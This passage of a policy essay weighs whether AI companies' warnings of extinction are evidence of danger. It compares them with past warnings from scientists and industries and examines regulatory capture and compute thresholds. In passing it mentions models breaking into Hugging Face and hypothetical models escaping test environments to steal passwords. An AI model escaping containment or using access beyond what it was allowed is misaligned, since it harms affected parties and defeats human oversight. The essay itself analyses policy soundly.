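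The fact that AI companies profit from fear is not by itself evidence that AI is safe. A profit motive raises the false-alarm rate and so brings the likelihood ratio down towards 1. At exactly 1, a warning leaves the listener who began at 5% still at 5%. To push the belief below 5%, a critic would have to show that safe companies are more likely to warn than dangerous ones. That is conceivable, since a company with something terrible to hide might keep quiet while harmless ones boasted. But people who accuse the companies of hype seldom argue for this, and without it they have only removed a piece of evidence for danger.

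The same reasoning also weakens the inference that campaigners want to draw. If the danger of AI doesn't depend on the companies' greed, it doesn't depend on their fear either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this when they say that an unprofitable warning also proves nothing. A campaigner who uses their argument to dismiss the charge of hype cannot consistently offer the developers' fear as the main proof of danger, and has to argue from the technology itself.

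Still, Yudkowsky and Soares go too far if they mean that motives are nearly irrelevant to what a listener should believe. A used-car dealer's commission doesn't affect the engine, but it greatly reduces how much a buyer can learn from the dealer's claim that the engine is fine. A buyer who is also a mechanic can ignore the dealer and inspect the engine. Most legislators can't inspect AI systems this way, so the speaker's motives are a good part of the evidence available to them.

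The page does not rely only on arguments about the technology. To show that the worry is not ordinary hype, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers, "hundreds of visibly nervous researchers", and people without corporate incentives, themselves included, who gave warnings years before the companies existed. This last group's warnings are useful evidence because a wish to sell AI cannot explain them. They do less to rule out honest error, and people who run an institute and sell a book about the danger are not quite disinterested. The page also cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill everyone at perhaps 15%. Khan had no AI product to promote, but she is a lawyer and presumably formed her estimate by listening to people who study AI. By Goldman's test, her estimate adds little to what those people had already said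 publicly.

Goldman suggests that listeners who can neither judge the technical arguments nor rely on the speakers' motives can watch experts argue with each other. If one side keeps producing rebuttals and the other never answers them, a novice has some reason to think the first side knows more, even without understanding every point. He warns that quick, smooth replies may come from coaching instead of knowledge. A committee could reduce that risk by having AI developers and their critics answer each other's objections in writing, where smooth delivery matters less and a missing answer is easier to spot.

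## How earlier inventors and industries spoke about the dangers of their work

A developer's warning is strong evidence of danger only if makers of safe technologies seldom give similar warnings. Step 3 of the argument assumes that they seldom do, but the historical record is more mixed. Scientists have warned about their own discoveries several times since 1939, and companies have been asking for regulation for more than a century. Other companies have denied for decades that their products were harmful, even when their own researchers knew they were.

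### The physicists who built the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about the atomic bomb twice, with opposite aims. In 1939 he wrote most of the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on such a weapon. The letter helped set the American bomb project in motion, according to *The Atomic Bomb*, a guide for history teachers. By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, the first test was five weeks away, and Szilard was trying to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan without warning.

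He and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, put their case in a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic science, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that a treaty would need. It suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking international control, either by rationing uranium ore or by keeping account of every pound mined. The scientists did not claim to be experts on policy, but they thought they deserved a hearing because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". Step 1 is much the same claim about AI developers.

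The scientists who wrote the Franck Report had no product to sell. They risked their careers, and because the report fell under the Espionage Act, they also risked prosecution if they went public. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) states that when Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war was out of town. It is uncertain whether the secretary ever read it.

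In July, Szilard (1945) tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States*, in which he and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman did not see the petition before Hiroshima. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, the FBI was by then following Szilard, and the general in charge of the project had asked Winston Churchill's science adviser how to combat him. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" on lists that often gave the date a person's employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were a tool of retaliation.

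Much of the forecast came true. Franck and colleagues estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. But they thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, and the one that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. They had not designed the weapon, which may explain the mistake. They also thought an arms race would probably lead to a nuclear war, which has not happened in more than eighty years.

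The United States proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international inspectors have done some of the bookkeeping that Franck and colleagues had in mind. But sixty years after the report, Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, judged that its main questions about bomb material and arms races were still unresolved. The scientists also had a harder task than today's advocates of AI regulation because the bomb was a government project from the start, so they were asking the state to restrain itself.

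### The biologists who paused

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, made some of the first in the early 1970s by combining a monkey virus that can cause tumours with genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into living *E. coli* and from there into laboratory workers. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off on further experiments. Other scientists went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes still worked.

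In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, described the risk as "potential rather than demonstrated" and admitted that a pause would mean losing worthwhile research. Time's *Doomsday* cited only one precedent, from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Many biologists protested against the pause, but all of them observed it.

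Boyer is a closer precedent for today's AI developers than Szilard is. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) points out that early gene cloning excited entrepreneurs as well as alarming scientists. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method before the end of 1974, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. He had publicly asked for a pause on some uses of his own technique and later made a fortune from it, but this doesn't show that he was insincere.

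In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most of the scientists agreed to resume work under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued in July 1976. The rules matched each type of experiment with a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria. At the middle of three levels of weakening, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money. Members of Congress proposed bills, but none became law.

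Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thought the public trusted the scientists because the people raising the alarm "had every incentive to be left free" to do the work. This is the reasoning of step 2, and it persuaded people. But the danger the scientists feared apparently did not exist. Berg reports that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and he accepts that the colleagues who saw no risk were right. Infectious disease specialists concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain could not be turned into an epidemic germ, and NIH began to relax the rules soon afterwards.

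This case complicates the move from steps 1–3 to step 4. The inventors of the technique gave a sincere and almost unprecedented warning, against their immediate interests, and it turned out to be a false alarm. But they had claimed only that nobody knew whether the experiments were safe, and had asked for time to find out. This weak version of the argument worked well here. The pause was short, the checks got done, and the rules included a provision for changing them.

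Berg was less sure in 1977, when the controversy was at its height. In an interview that year, quoted by Distillations, he defended the pause as right for its time but could not say whether he would make the same choice again. By 2004 he considered the episode a success, partly because scientists had avoided restrictive national laws. He also mentions that they had a stake in "not leaving the rules" to other people. Their warning meant giving up some experiments, but it helped them keep control of their field. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work on later disputes, because he thought they involved too much economic self-interest and too little common ground. Hardly any companies had money at stake in biology in 1975, but some of the world's largest do in AI in 2026.

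### Warnings about things that did not exist yet

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came closer than any of these scientists to what AI developers now say. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine, Joy (2000) said that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cause human extinction. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but he thought these technologies would need only knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. He expected computers to match the power of the human brain by about 2030, and feared that he was creating "tools which will enable the construction of the technology that may replace our species". He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism about intelligent machines had set off Joy's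 fears, disagreed. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) thought such technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Joy risked some ridicule but not much money, because Sun sold computers and software, and few customers would have cancelled an order over its chief scientist's fear of tiny self-copying robots. The American government did roughly the opposite of what he wanted and launched a national nanotechnology programme. He thought it quite likely that within 20 years someone would make the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, but nobody has done so. Many readers in 2000 took his fears about intelligent machines for science fiction, but bills in Congress now address them.

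Heritable gene editing changes DNA that children will pass on to their own children. The CRISPR technique had made editing far easier by 2015, when two groups of scientists published warnings within days of each other. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, joined Baltimore, Berg and others in *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*, which strongly discouraged attempts to make gene-edited babies. In *Don't edit the human germ line*, Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues (2015) called on scientists to stop editing human reproductive cells even for research.

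Edward Lanphier was the chief executive of Sangamo BioSciences, which was developing gene-editing treatments whose changes patients would not pass on to their children. He and his co-authors openly worried that a public outcry over edited babies would hold back such treatments. Lanphier was warning the public about the technology his business depended on, but about a use that his company did not sell and that could have damaged the one it hoped to sell.

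In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Some people had feared in 2015 that somebody would do this too soon. In March 2019, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) called on countries to forbid the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Its 18 authors included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Both had co-founded gene-editing companies, but the moratorium would have cost them little because those companies worked on treatments that patients would not pass on. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Congress had barred the US drug regulator from considering such trials since 2015. It is not publicly known whether the editing harmed the girls.

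Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life gave up more. The molecules of life are "handed", like gloves, and all known organisms use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In Think Global Health, two of the 38 scientists who published a warning in *Science* in December 2024 explain that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to as well. It could then spread like an invasive species and kill people, animals and perhaps crops. They expected someone could build one within 10 to 30 years.

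Some of the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life had spent years working towards it. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* names Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who told Zimmer (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". The group's announcement, JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), confirms that early work had begun. As far as anyone knows, that work has since stopped. The scientists still want research on single mirror molecules to continue, because it may lead to drugs. Their sacrifice is therefore limited, but giving up a long-held ambition is still better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter.

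Governments have cautiously started to act. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It applies only to federally supported research for now, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, so a private laboratory could carry on. By September, no government had passed a law against such research, according to Huxiu's Chinese article on the policy, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether a ban made sense yet.

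They disagree much less about the danger of mirror life. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" nobody should create it. Cara (2026) observes in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that the people who think it feasible are often the same people who want to stop it. No one can yet say whether they are right. Biologists could check their fears about recombinant DNA with weakened bacteria in a sealed room, but fully testing the fears about mirror bacteria would require making some.

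### Companies that denied what they knew

Tobacco is the usual example of an industry that lied about its product. In late 1953 researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on mice gave them cancer. On 4 January 1954 most of the large American tobacco companies replied with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research. Eleven months earlier, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, one of those companies, had surveyed the evidence for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The government required warnings on packets from 1966, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

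In 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, told its managers that the most likely way people were changing the climate was by releasing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares every known projection of warming that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the scoring method. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as that of academic and government scientists.

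In public, Exxon spent years stressing how uncertain climate science was. In 1997, shortly before governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

Both cases partly support step 3. These companies had inside knowledge of a grave danger, and their leaders played it down. AI executives who talk about extinction are not doing that. But the timing of the denials limits the comparison. Exxon was fairly open about climate change around 1980, when the harm was distant and no law seemed likely. Its scientists published in journals, and it equipped a tanker to measure carbon dioxide at sea. Its denials came later, once governments were thinking about cutting the use of oil. The tobacco companies issued their denials when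 smokers were already dying and could sue.

Today's AI executives mostly warn about a future catastrophe, which has no victims who could sue them. Their position is closer to Exxon's in 1980 than to the cigarette makers' in 1954, and their frankness now is poor evidence of what they would say if it threatened most of their income.

Exxon's projections also show that people inside a company can forecast the effects of its product well, at least when they have good physics. The accurate forecasts were in reports and papers that few outsiders read, while the chief executive said something else on stage. This is a good argument for the weak version of the inference from warnings to regulation, since inspectors who could read a company's internal research would not have to guess what its leaders believed.

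### Companies that asked for rules

Companies ask lawmakers for regulation more often than Durbin suggested in 2023, when he told Altman that they very rarely do. Theodore Vail became president of the telephone company AT&T in 1907, when independent rivals served about half of American telephones. In that year's annual report he accepted public control, provided that it was independent, intelligent, considerate, thorough and just. He complained that competing networks wasted money and could not reach each other's customers, not that telephones were dangerous. Regulation helped him replace the competition with what he called "universal service". State commissions set rates, Congress relaxed the antitrust rules for telephone mergers in 1921, and AT&T kept its dominance until the government broke it up in 1984.

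In 1999 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, acknowledged on its website the overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. It then spent most of a decade lobbying for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, which it got in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The act limited advertising, which favors the company with the best-known brand, and did not allow the agency to ban cigarettes outright. Smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Leading public health groups also supported it, so Philip Morris's gain does not prove that the law harmed the public.

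In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called in the Washington Post for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy, and moving personal data between services. Facebook had just had a year of scandal over its handling of users' data, and two weeks earlier a gunman had livestreamed his murder of worshippers in Christchurch on the site. Zuckerberg got little of this in law, since Congress passed no general privacy act. But he was able to present Facebook as a company that wanted regulation, and to share the blame for hard decisions with governments that had not made them.

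AT&T gained the most from regulation and Facebook the least. These cases show that a request for regulation is, on its own, almost no evidence of danger. Vail asked for regulation without claiming any danger. Philip Morris and Facebook admitted to harms that doctors and journalists had already exposed, so their admissions, like Harris's about the cocaine in his suitcases, revealed little.

### What may be new

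Many earlier scientists feared their own discoveries, and many companies asked for regulation. It is harder to find a company head who said, before any outsider had proved it, that the technology they were selling might kill everyone.

Joy warned of extinction, but Sun did not sell the machines he feared. Lanphier warned about a use his company had no plans for. Philip Morris admitted, after decades of denial, that the product it sold was lethal, but the danger was limited to users and the people around them. Joy recounts that the Manhattan Project physicists worried at first that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, until a revised calculation cut the estimated chance to three in a million. They worked in secret for a government, and they had physics that could settle the question, whereas nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

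The statements of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis since 2023 are probably new in business. But when they warn that AI could wipe out humanity, they mean later systems that their companies are working towards, not the chatbots now on sale. A customer can believe the whole warning and still feel safe buying the current product, so the warning does less harm to the business than it might seem to. A car company would be in much more trouble if it said its present models might explode than if it worried about its cars of 2035.

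The novelty of these warnings also helps the argument less than its advocates suppose. If no company head has ever spoken this way about a product, safe or dangerous, we have no track record by which to judge the present warnings. They may be new because the danger is new, or because the people giving them differ from earlier industry leaders. Several founders of AI companies worried about superintelligence before they had anything to sell, while few people in oil or tobacco worried about their products that early.

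### Why the cases give no success rate

Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conceded to Canadian legislators that many of the people who had warned about past technologies were wrong, but said in the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, that some had been right, and gave nuclear weapons as the example. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks such warnings are always wrong, but it doesn't show how often they are right. The five warnings by scientists described above don't show this either, and it is difficult even to judge them as right or wrong.

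| Warning | Reason to count it as correct | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | The arms race came, about as fast as predicted | No nuclear war has followed |
| Berg letter, 1974 | It claimed only that the risk was unknown | No harm has appeared |
| Joy, 2000 | Powerful AI is arriving roughly on his schedule | No self-copying nanobots, and no extinction |
| Gene editing, 2015 and 2019 | Somebody edited babies within four years | No known wider harm |
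| Mirror life, 2024 | Experts mostly agree about the danger | Nobody can test it yet |

None of the five warnings counts as correct if the worst outcome the speakers feared must have happened, but four could count under a more generous standard. Outcomes alone also can't show whether a warning was correct, because a warning that people heed may prevent the harm and then look like a false alarm.

The cases are not independent either. Berg and Baltimore signed the 1974 letter and the 2015 gene-editing warning, and Berg also co-wrote the 2019 call for a moratorium. Joy drew heavily on the story of the atomic scientists. Researchers met at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss mirror life, as AI researchers had in 2017 to agree on principles for their field. These people were partly following one another's example, so five warnings are fewer than five separate tests of how well scientists judge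 danger.

A worse problem is that the list includes only cases people remember. They remember the Franck Report because the bomb turned out to matter so much, and Asilomar because biologists were proud of it. History books leave out the engineer who wrote a worried memo about a technology that came to nothing. They also can't include a correct warning of human extinction that went unheeded, because nobody would be left to record it. We can therefore infer less from the absence of such a case than it seems.

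Even a complete list of warnings would not be enough to calculate the false-alarm rate from the previous section, because that also requires counting the makers of safe technologies who gave no warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 important technologies were gravely dangerous, and that the makers warned about five of those ten and about ten of the 990 safe ones. The false-alarm rate is then only about 1%, and a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 50. But ten of the 15 warnings, or two-thirds, were false. Most past alarms could therefore have come to nothing even if makers of safe products hardly ever raise one.

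In the same example, the makers of five dangerous technologies kept quiet, and real cases of this are easy to find. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safe coolant for refrigerators. In 1930 he inhaled some in front of an audience and blew out a candle to show that they were harmless. Nobody knew then that they would damage the ozone layer. Two university chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked that out in 1974, the year of the Berg letter, and the manufacturers fought them for years.

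## How warnings could profit the companies that give them

AT&T asked for public control in 1907 and got rules that helped it dominate American telephones for most of the century. Critics suspect that AI companies' warnings serve a similar purpose. A warning might make a company's products sound powerful, bring in rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, or give it an excuse to stop racing its competitors. If so, a company whose technology was safe might still issue warnings, and the false-alarm rate would be high.

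These motives would lead companies to behave differently. A company using warnings as advertising would talk mostly about what its own models can do, and would talk loudest when it needed money. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would attach to its warning a legal proposal that would cost them more. A company that was tired of racing its competitors would ask for permission to make agreements with them.

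### Danger as advertising

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found the research team Google Brain, describes how warnings can serve as advertising in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Investors may reason that a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Fear is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company present itself as the one safe supplier in a dangerous market. Ng thinks people can slide into this without planning to. They give a mild warning, enjoy the praise, give a stronger one, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. His account therefore doesn't require anyone to lie, and he admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

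Critics of a technology can end up advertising it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but calls the results terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps promoting to investors. Meta actually claims to be amazingly good at making people buy things, and a critic who accuses it of controlling minds is repeating that sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to talk of AI doom. The term fits journalists and campaigners better than AI developers, who can make their own boasts instead of repeating someone else's.

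People have suspected OpenAI of using warnings as advertising since February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

Warnings about some dangers advertise a product much better than warnings about others. A bank might pay extra for a model that finds software flaws no human could find, even though the same model would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, but it would not pay extra for one that might break out of its test environment and steal passwords. The advertising theory therefore explains warnings about misuse better than warnings about losing control, which were the most prominent warnings of 2026. The theory is more plausible when the audience is investors, because they are buying a share of future models. An investor who hears that a company may soon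 build something beyond human control may also conclude that the company is ahead of its competitors.

The timing of the warnings looks suspicious. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that within a fortnight in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), which carries the agency's report, adds that the companies used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that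 it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

But the companies did not choose when Coxon resigned, and OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted its models to break into Hugging Face. The companies also raise money so often that almost any warning would come shortly before or after a fundraising round. Testing whether they time warnings to help raise money would require a dated list of warnings, to see whether they become more frequent before each round and less frequent afterwards.

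Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. This disclosure is weak evidence for either side, because American law makes a company liable to its shareholders if it leaves an important risk out of such a document. Anthropic's chief executive had warned of catastrophe for years, so the company could hardly have left this risk out, whether or not it believed the warnings.

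Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement by comparing a company's share price just afterwards with the price that the rest of the market would predict. In September 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so a researcher studying Amodei's essay or Coxon's posts would have had to use the share prices of suppliers and backers such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which move for many other reasons. Private funding rounds come too rarely to show the effect of a single essay. Ng's claim that danger attracts investors is plausible, but he gives no figures for it. His argument shows only that a company could have this motive, not how much a warning is worth to it.

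### Rules that cost rivals more

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this because a few companies with a lot at stake will work harder to influence a rule than a large public that is barely affected by it. A rule that moves $1 billion from 100 million customers to five companies costs each customer $10 and gives each company $200 million, so the companies hire lobbyists while most of the customers never notice. Stigler thought that one of the things an industry most wants from the state is control over the entry of new competitors.

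A company can even gain from a rule that costs it money, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a short 1983 paper. Suppose a company spends $80 to provide something it sells for $100. A new rule adds $1 to its own cost and $5 to its rivals' costs. The rivals raise their prices, and the market price rises by $3. The company now earns $2 more on each sale, so its total profit rises if it doesn't lose many customers. The same is true of any rule that raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own cost. The rivals don't have to go out of business, and the company doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. So an AI company may be right that a law it supports would be expensive for it, and could still profit from that law.

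Bruce Yandle, another economist, described in 1983 how such rules win public support. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the bans because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close competing shops. The Baptists' support makes the law respectable, which helps the bootleggers profit from it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies this argument to AI, while accepting that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere".

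Proving that a warning is sincere doesn't refute the charge of capture, because Yandle's story depends on the Baptists being sincere. The Baptist and the bootlegger are also harder to separate in AI, where the same executive can fear extinction and profit from a law meant to prevent it. Amodei argues that a company's good example influences rivals more when the company is ahead. Someone who believes this has a safety reason to want almost anything that helps Anthropic's sales, and may not be able to tell whether they are motivated by safety or profit.

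David Sacks has made this charge for more than a year. In 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for slow service. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good answer to the fear that rules would cripple AI, but it doesn't answer the charge of capture, since an industry can thrive because its rules keep newcomers out.

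### A $20 million rule

To judge Sacks's argument about fixed costs, suppose a safety law costs every developer, large or small, $20 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. The legislature may or may not exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Company's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (start-up) | 40% | 0% |
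| $490 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| $600 million (challenger) | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion (leader) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption spares the start-up but leaves the $600 million challenger, which is the bigger threat to the leader, paying 33 times the leader's share of revenue. A size exemption thus answers the complaint that regulation kills start-ups better than the charge that it protects incumbents. It also penalises growth past the threshold, because a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million then owes $20 million. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by phasing in the duties, or by making the largest companies pay for a public testing service that smaller ones could use free of charge.

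Whether $20 million would deter a serious competitor depends on its other costs. The blogger Scott Alexander has estimated that safety rules add at most 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. For a $1 billion training run, 2% is $20 million. A company that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $20 million, and the price of chips keeps out far more newcomers than the rule does. The rule would matter more in a market where newcomers could build good models cheaply.

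Open-weight models provide much of that cheap competition, and some rules could stop them without being expensive to follow. A developer that has published a model's trained parameters can't withdraw them, monitor how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. A law requiring developers to monitor every user would be routine for a company that runs its models on its own computers but impossible for one that gives them away. Ng accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to put such burdens on their open-weight rivals. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

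An honest regulator might also want to restrict open weights. Published weights cannot be recalled, which is a good reason not to publish a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A rule against open weights can therefore both benefit the leading companies and protect the public. Evidence of regulatory capture would have to come from the rule's details, such as whether it also covers models too weak to do much harm.

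### What a limit on computing power catches

Many legislators have decided which models a law covers by the amount of computing used to train them, measured in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, for the general-purpose models it regulates most closely.

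Anthropic supported SB 53. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said better algorithms had produced many of the recent gains, a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models, and relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A law that uses training compute to identify the most dangerous models can therefore miss models at the frontier.

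A believer in regulatory capture could see this as strong evidence. Anthropic had backed a legal threshold that most of its later models turned out to fall below, and outsiders could not tell because AI companies keep their training figures secret. A less efficient rival with an equally capable model might have been above the threshold.

But McCandlish's other statements don't fit the capture theory well. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. Nobody outside the company can check that, and Anthropic hasn't seen its rivals' figures either. Still, a company that wanted the law to target its rivals' models could have left the threshold where it was. Anthropic's broader position had also changed by then. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy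 on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", and that safety advocates had concentrated on them because little else seemed possible.

On 30 November, Sacks said that the lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOPs, was about 100 times below the level of leading models, which he put at 10²⁷. He also said that it would burden smaller developers and benefit richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, because most of this year's Claude models exceed the threshold by less than a factor of ten.

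Sacks has a stronger point about money. Training a model at the lower threshold costs roughly $14 million. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, the industry's standard in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, and each chip-hour costs about $2. Newer chips would do it for less. For a developer at this level, the imaginary $20 million rule would cost more than the training run. Whether Anthropic's proposal would be this burdensome depends on how the law defines a "large" developer. If the law applied only to developers above both a low computing threshold and a high revenue threshold, it would exempt most start-ups, although the $600 million challenger would still pay.

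The companies are already suggesting replacements. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November that companies set common limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but thinks loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits, including that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The public has learned from this exchange, but the companies that a limit would bind are supplying both the measure and the data.

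### What policy experts saw

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues found that AI companies influence the American government partly by setting the terms of measurement. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked them which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and which channels of influence mattered most.

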